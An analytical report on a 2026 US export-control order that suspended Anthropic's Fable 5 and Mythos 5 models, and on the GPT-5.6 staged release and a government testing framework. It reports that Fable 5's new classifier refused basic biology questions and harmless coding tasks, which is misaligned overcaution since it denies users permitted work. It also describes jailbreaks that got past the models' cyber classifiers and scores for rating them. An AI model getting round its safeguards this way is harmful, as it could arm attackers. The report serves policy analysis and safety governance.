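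BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they typically concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and often come before a broader public restriction. Those cases involve a physical product going to a known customer in a known country. The Anthropic letter applied to all foreign nationals everywhere, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

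### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick cited two authorities in the letter. One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, set out in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The section lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so a licence requirement is close to a ban.

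The section defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work on military equipment that supports an armed service's intelligence organisation. Breaking into a bank's network might not qualify. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach such an organisation, which is easier to show. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, still finds a factual basis for the risk in what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities.

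The harder problem is that the section concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order restricted foreigners from every country. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order even cut off UK AISI, part of an allied government, while it was testing the models.

The government would probably cite the risk of diversion. A Russian intelligence officer, for example, could open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic might never know. In a letter of 26 June that exempted some users of Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous customers in many countries, but a poor one for restricting UK AISI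 or Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act. It has no list of countries, and it expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". It therefore seems to fit a worldwide order about a new technology.

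But the section covers only technology that the government has already identified as "emerging and foundational" and essential to national security. The U.S. Code requires officials from several agencies to identify such technology together. They must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

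Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed this process (Members of Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that Commerce's June letter had no interagency review, but that doesn't settle whether it did, because agencies could have identified the technology earlier. A public comment period, however, would have left a record that Commerce could point to.

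The department could also argue that an interim control is pointless if officials must finish a lengthy process first. That makes practical sense, but the statute's text is against it. Congress authorized BIS to use interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to" the process, so these controls seem to replace only the rulemaking that comes after identification.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

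Both authorities apply only to exports and related transfers. Suppose three German citizens work with Fable 5. One is an Anthropic employee in California who handles the model's weights, another is a customer in Chicago, and the third is a customer in Berlin. The first two are in the United States on temporary visas. (Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the rules.)

None of them can receive an export unless the regulations cover the model. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item that was. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced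 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. The lack of a list entry does not by itself invalidate the order, because section 744.22 covers any item "subject to the EAR", listed or not.

Published software is outside the EAR. The Harvard essay calls this exception a plausible defence for Anthropic, though the company had never published Fable 5's weights. The defence is stronger under the government's own theory that giving people access to a model counts as releasing it, because Anthropic had then arguably released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The exception would not cover Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. It also favours open-weight models, which anyone can copy, over models that stay on a developer's guarded servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) calls it ironic that open-weight models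 have so far escaped these controls.

The next question is whether anyone exported the model. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* includes sending an item out of the country and "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release is a deemed export to that person's home country. The Berlin customer's case depends on whether the model left the country, and the other two cases depend on whether Anthropic released it to the people involved.

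The employee is the easiest case for the government. Weights are the model in usable form, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. The Chicago customer sees only an answer on a screen, not the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. By that standard, the answer does not give the customer the model itself.

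The Berlin customer gets no more than that. BIS had also issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing that support the same conclusion. In 2009 it decided that renting out computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR. Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* summarises a 2011 finding that a foreign technician does not receive a deemed export of customers' data merely by maintaining a cloud company's servers. The technician's access to other controlled software or technology could still need a licence, which is consistent with treating Anthropic's employee differently from its customers.

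The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) issued the opinion closest to the Fable 5 case in November 2014, in response to a company whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. BIS concluded that this was not an export of the software. The lawyer DeButts (2014) told cloud vendors that they now had a complete picture of how to serve foreign customers legally. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the three BIS opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

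The definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write and can read, "but not object code", which computers run and people can barely read. The Chicago customer could therefore receive a complete program as object code without a deemed export taking place, so it would be strange if merely using a program on somebody else's server counted as one. The exclusion doesn't cover sending object code out of the country, which can still be an export, but the Berlin customer receives no code from the model's developer.

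In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to control such access. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

If the weights were controlled technology, the order had a fairly strong legal basis for the employee under the rules as BIS had explained them. The better reading of those rules is that Anthropic had not exported the model to the two customers.

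### The best case for the government

The strongest argument for the order is that the model's answers may be exports. In the 2014 opinion, BIS said that no software leaves the country when a foreign customer uses it remotely, but added that "there may be export of technology", as quoted in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*. If Fable 5 gives the Berlin customer working code for a cyberattack, some technical information has crossed a border.

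The export rules already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use them. The user would clearly have received that answer, so this argument avoids the question of whether access is a release.

Very few answers contain such information, however. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Most of the answers he restricted also did not exist yet, which raises the problem of potential access again. Rozenshtein himself thinks the blanket ban would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users. The company and the government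 disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger. If enough answers amount to a copy, access might look like a slow transfer of the model. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS doesn't treat object code as a deemed export just because this is possible. Distillation also takes a great many requests, so it is a good reason to limit heavy or suspicious users but a weak reason to cut off a customer who asks a few questions a day.

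A national-security justification would help the government in court, because judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on foreign threats, especially when the evidence is classified. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the precautionary argument that officials who fear a jailbreak will give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Loveless calls this argument persuasive.

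It is persuasive about how much evidence officials need before they act, but it doesn't show that there was an export to stop. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the government could expect more deference on its assessment of the danger than on the meaning of "export". Congress appears to have accepted the deemed-export rule over the years, as the Harvard essay acknowledges, but as BIS had explained it, that rule did not cover ordinary cloud services.

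### A power without standards

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, was more troubled by the lack of standards than by the legal basis. He found the framework plausible on its face, unlike the administration's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But it did not specify how dangerous a model had to be, how good the evidence had to be, or what a developer could do to get the restriction lifted. He described the result as a "standardless" letter based on disputed facts and personal conflicts, and argued that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

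The four House members found the same gap. They asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and who would decide when to restore access. A letter about chips raises fewer such questions because officials can compare a chip's performance with published limits and look up the buyer.

Flexible powers help in an emergency because nobody can write a rule in advance for every kind of flaw. Just Security adds that an administration opposed to broader AI safety rules may have no tool except private, one-off orders. But a severity threshold wouldn't have slowed officials down much in June, and they could have cited it to critics who suspected a grudge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark isn't evidence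 of why Lutnick acted, but it would have mattered less if officials had had a published standard to point to.

Kessler defended the decision in July without describing a standard. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was a job for CAISI, another part of the department. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409. No court has confirmed the legal basis for such an export restriction.

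### Other powers the government could have used

Sanctions law would have avoided much of the argument about exports, because sanctions can cover a service whether or not it is an export of technology. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can restrict many kinds of dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses this power to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia.

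IEEPA is also limited, because the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In the U.S. government's *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a brief in an unrelated sanctions case, government lawyers acknowledged that this exemption limits what a ban on services can cover. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers qualify, because the Treasury's version of the exemption covers material that already exists, and an answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it.

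Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology controls on anything the IEEPA exemptions describe, so the Harvard essay is only partly right to describe this exemption as a limit that the EAR lacks. If Fable 5's answers are informational materials, the exemption limits one of the letter's two authorities, as it would limit sanctions.

Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information and communications technology, would have been a worse choice. President Trump issued it in 2019 to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States. It also calls for officials to identify foreign adversaries, and it would be hard to designate every foreigner as one.

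The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two further options under its own rules. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* explains that it can restrict what Americans do to support military-intelligence organisations, even when no controlled item is involved. This would avoid the question of what Anthropic had exported, but Anthropic could have gone on serving everyone except those organisations. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish a temporary listing, known as 0Y521, for all models above a stated technical level. Developers would then know whether their models were controlled, but the listing would not make remote access an export.

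The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty, is better suited to obtaining information than to stopping a service. It also lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and services. Using those powers to make a developer withdraw a model from its customers would be new and legally doubtful.

| Power | Likely speed | Main legal risk if used to stop a hosted model |
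|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Hours | Answering a prompt may not be an export |
| Limits on Americans' support for military intelligence | Hours, by individual notice | Too narrow for a worldwide shutdown |
| Temporary 0Y521 listing | As long as it takes to draft and publish a rule | Covers the model, but perhaps not remote access to it |
| IEEPA sanctions | Days, if lawyers have a draft ready | Exemption for informational materials |
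| Defense Production Act | Days for a demand for information | No clear power to stop a service |

The speeds are estimates, since nobody has used the last four against a deployed model. They help explain why officials in a hurry chose the letter. IEEPA comes closest to covering access to a service, but using it would have required a presidential order or a new Treasury measure under an existing order. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

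### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order, and it told reporters it was grateful for their help. It did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, builds software for lawyers. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so it could not have used Fable 5 normally even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans.

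Legion filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, and that Fable 5 was informational material. It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, saying it could never regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would prevent the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

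The export statute's exemption from ordinary review weakened the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the statute was stronger, because the exemption doesn't give an agency powers that Congress never granted.

The court never reached either claim. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". An 18-day order can do a great deal of damage and end before a court can rule on it, particularly if the developer prefers to negotiate.

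### What remains undecided

Commerce withdrew the restriction but not the legal theory behind it. Lutnick wrote in the letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". That wording still implies Commerce could require one.

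Whether export-control law allowed the June order depends on three questions that the Legion case left open: whether access to a hosted model is an export, whether BIS can use a rule about listed countries to restrict the whole world, and whether BIS must publicly identify an emerging technology before imposing an interim control. The Remote Access Security Act would answer the first question if it became law. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

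Other companies have to guess how broadly the theory applies. Mayer Brown offers a narrow reading, in which BIS was concerned only with models that can produce offensive cyber tools. On a broad reading, any American company could need a licence to let foreigners use its AI products over the internet, or to let its own foreign engineers maintain the systems that run them.

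## 13 June to 9 July 2026: restoring Fable 5 and clearing GPT-5.6

The restriction on Fable 5, imposed after the model's release, ended through negotiation and a technical fix while the legal questions remained unresolved. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, then trained a new classifier to block the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. During the same weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not yet been released.

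### How the restriction ended

Mythos 5 returned first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it for selected American organisations, writing that the talks had made "significant progress". The article describes the recipients as government organisations, while DW describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, came back before the protected version, Fable 5. Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic knew who they were, so officials could judge how likely each was to pass the model to a foreign military. Fable 5 was open to anyone, and its safety depended on the classifiers that Amazon's researchers had got past.

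When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests a change, most likely the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments to the government. Lutnick also kept open the possibility of a new order. In a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he reserved the right to reconsider a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and the three cloud companies followed soon after.

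Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global AI governance. Officials who learn that a danger is smaller than they feared should lift the restriction quickly. But the government did not publish the evidence behind its reversal, so other developers couldn't tell what they would need to show in a similar dispute.

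### Anthropic's retest

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. It says every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, and names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

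Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-class model. It believed the researchers had got Fable 5 to do only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it omits the prompts, the number of attempts, and how often each model succeeded. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts "could identify" it, but would be much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. A flaw is also easier to find again when the tester already knows which code contains it.

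The retest also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't show what else the same technique would have unlocked. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the flaws in the report were only a sample of what an attacker could get. Testing that claim would require applying the technique to much harder tasks and comparing the results with those from Mythos 5. Neither side has published such a test.

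Amazon has not publicly settled the matter. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the company does not share details of its discussions with governments about security risks. Amazon's participation in the review does not mean it endorsed Anthropic's conclusion.

CAISI's opinion is known only through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the department to act. This doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because a safeguard can be strong overall and still have one serious flaw.

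CAISI does not appear to have published its own findings on Fable 5, possibly for reasons unrelated to what it found. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials told CAISI, days after the June executive order, to stop publishing its model evaluations.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

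A 1% failure rate can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real chance is probably lower, because similar requests tend to be blocked for the same reason and repeated attempts may trigger Anthropic's monitoring. The 1% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and the rate for a different technique could be higher or lower.

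Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter article, claims that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought them strong, but did not attribute the percentage to CAISI.

When the new classifier blocks Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, but Anthropic's retest found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit demonstration. If the retest is right, the classifier does very little to hinder an attacker. It was more useful for ending the dispute, because officials could point to a specific flaw that Anthropic had closed.

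Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 had become more restrictive with coding tasks and refused basic biology questions, although the classifier was meant for cybersecurity. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its writer was switched to Opus 4.8 while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

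### Whether the order was proportionate

The comparison with other models matters because a shutdown prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't cause by other means. If attackers can find the same flaws with Kimi K2.7, taking Fable 5 offline mainly deprives defenders of a tool.

Officials did not have this comparison when they acted on 12 June. Anthropic claimed that evening that other public models could find the same flaws, but the government had no time to check. Acting first could still have been reasonable. Suppose that a day without Fable 5 does society 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a severe jailbreak open for a day does 50 units of harm that no other tool would have made possible. A one-day shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is severe exceeds 1 in 50.

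The numbers are invented, but a 2% chance would not have been an extreme estimate that Friday. UK AISI had already made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and the NSA reportedly thought there was sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. If officials had waited for proof, attackers might have been using the vulnerability in the meantime.

The same calculation is a poor defence of an order with no end date. Each day of testing should change the estimate, and checking other models for a short list of known flaws takes days at most. Once the comparison showed that the chance of severe harm was below the threshold, each further day offline would do more harm than good. A temporary halt of, say, 72 hours, renewable only if testers confirmed the danger, would have suited the uncertainty better.

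*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for such reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants, test it on models from other developers, and judge its severity. Trying variants would show how far the technique could reach, which Anthropic's retest left open. The government would then choose a response based on that severity, from a patch or identity checks on users to a complete cutoff.

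### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on the four criteria that Anthropic had proposed in June: capability gain over existing tools, breadth across different attacks, ease of weaponisation (how little effort and skill an attack takes) and discoverability.

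Assessors score capability gain first, and if it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not block the jailbreak quickly.

Two hypothetical cases show how this works. In one, a blogger posts a prompt that gets a new model to find a flaw in a hotel booking site's code that free scanners and older models also find. In the other, someone posts a prompt that gets the model to write working attacks on banks, hospitals and water utilities using previously unknown flaws, something no other available model can do.

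| | Booking-site prompt | Infrastructure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because existing tools find the same flaw | Highest, because even experts gain a severe new ability |
| Breadth | Not scored | Highest, because it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Highest, because a beginner succeeds on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest, because the prompt is public |
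| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |
| Urgent order? | No | Yes, unless the developer withdraws the model or blocks the prompt at once |

The booking-site prompt is public, easy to use and would make an alarming headline, but a shutdown would protect nobody. The infrastructure prompt matches an example that Anthropic rates CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that example as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. If only a trusted researcher knew the infrastructure prompt, it would score zero for discoverability, and officials might have time to let the developer fix the problem while the model stayed online.

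Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale would not have settled the June dispute. Based on Anthropic's retest, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0. If the administration was right that the technique unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. The two sides would still have disagreed about how to score the technique, so it matters who does the testing. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, as it would if software vendors scored their own flaws. The CNAS proposal assigns the testing to CAISI and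 the NSA.

CNAS also proposes measuring whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out on its own. The CJS scale does not score this separately. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows why this measure is useful. CNAS notes that the testers had the jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and had extended it to multi-step tasks within days.

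Anthropic based its jailbreak scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security specialists have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and have learned to treat with caution. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it, and that US federal policy no longer uses the score to set repair deadlines. A jailbreak score can likewise miss how a model is being used, even though the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions.

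In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar scheme, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores nearly the same four properties from zero to three. A score of three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. A score of three for scope means the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The Forum advised against relying on the framework yet and invited comments until 21 December. Companies across the industry may adopt it more readily than a scale owned by Anthropic, but it still comes from the developers.

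### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper versions as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, OpenAI started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the group included around 20 organisations.

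A staged release begins with selected users and widens later. Developers had done this before on their own initiative. The Next Web (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first frontier model an American company had launched under a government-managed access list.

The request reportedly followed concerns in the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The administration wanted US intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to a report relayed in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). Sol was a plausible candidate for such caution because OpenAI rated it competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack,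 but did not produce a complete working exploit without human help. OpenAI therefore placed it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. Kundu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's description of a looser process, in which the company sent names and the government gave feedback. The two processes may have differed little in practice. Officials had cited no legal power to reject a customer, but Fable 5 was still offline when they made the request, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment.

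OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to making it a "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The distinction is useful because testing can reveal a flaw in the model, whereas choosing customers decides which companies get an advantage over their competitors. Officials published no eligibility criteria or appeal process. Dean Ball, the former administration adviser who had criticised the June order, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

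OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. During the preview, outside experts continued trying to break the safeguards, which OpenAI had already tested with more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips) of automated attacks. The human testing was worthwhile because UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, within six hours in April, as CNAS notes. Early customers' use of the model also showed whether the safeguards blocked or delayed legitimate work too often.

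The third use was a government review. CAISI ran it, with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross involved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. This suggests the review did more than delay the launch, though it doesn't show how much safer the changes made the model.

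### Withdrawal after release and restraint before it

| | Fable 5, withdrawn | GPT-5.6, held back |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Available for 3 days, then suspended for 18 days until the order ended | Delayed by 13 days |
| Who bore the cost | Existing users and businesses that had built on the model | People and businesses waiting for the model |
| Speed | About a day from the warning to the shutdown | Immediate, because the public did not yet have access |
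| How access returned | Selected Mythos 5 users first, then everyone | A small group first, then everyone |
| What the government needed | A legal power, or the developer's consent | Advance notice and the developer's consent |

Delaying GPT-5.6 was less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5, mainly because nobody had come to depend on GPT-5.6. A company can keep using its old model while it waits for a new one, but its product may stop working if it loses a model overnight. The delay still did harm that is harder to see, because defenders who would have used GPT-5.6 to find flaws in their software lost almost two weeks.

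Officials can reverse either measure by restoring access, but withdrawing a model can't undo what attackers have already done with it. Fable 5 was public for more than three days before it went offline, and anyone who had used it to find an exploit in that time kept the exploit. Holding a model back prevents this, and the developer can then widen access gradually while watching for trouble.

A preview might have prevented the Fable 5 crisis. Amazon's researchers needed at most two and a half days to find their technique. Anthropic could probably have trained the new classifier before the public release if it had first given Fable 5 to a small group of customers that included Amazon. But 20 organisations won't find everything that millions of users will, so a government that relies on previews still needs a way to respond after release.

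Restraint that a company agrees to is also harder to challenge in court than a government order. Legion LegalTech sued over Lutnick's order, although the case ended before a ruling. A company that officials kept off OpenAI's list would have found it much harder to sue, because the government had issued no order and OpenAI had agreed to the request.

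## August to December 2026: the US testing framework and its capacity

The review of GPT-5.6 depended on an informal request from officials. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 had called for a settled procedure, and on 3 August a White House official announced that the agencies had finished their voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline.

### What is public about the framework

Very little of the framework is public. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies classified both the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. The framework document is unclassified, but the White House would not release it. Officials also did not say when companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains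 hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. OpenAI had begun releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier.

Under the executive order, the Director of the NSA decides which models are covered. Developers can't refuse this designation, though they can decline to hand over a model. They also can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the agency may not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). However, the NSA presumably needs a developer's cooperation to assess an unreleased model. If a company stays out of the programme, the agency may not be able to test its model until launch day, when it can get access like any other customer.

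Crossing the threshold opens the 30-day access window but brings no penalty and no duty to delay the launch. An official could still cite the NSA's designation in an export-control letter, for example, as evidence that a model was dangerous. Such evidence would have answered some of the criticism of the June order.

It is also unclear which developers have joined. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but that did not commit them to anything. The White House held a staff-level meeting with industry on 4 August. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model, and concludes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

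Kosiba's "access" could mean testing a model for danger or using it for the NSA's own work. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience should make NSA staff better judges of a model's cyber capabilities, but it also gives developers a reason to hesitate before joining, because the agency that asks to examine a model for safety may also want to use it for espionage.

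### The exclusion of open-weight models

Around the time of the August meeting, the White House told major developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open models to become the preferred choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

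Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release is more valuable for them than for hosted models, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

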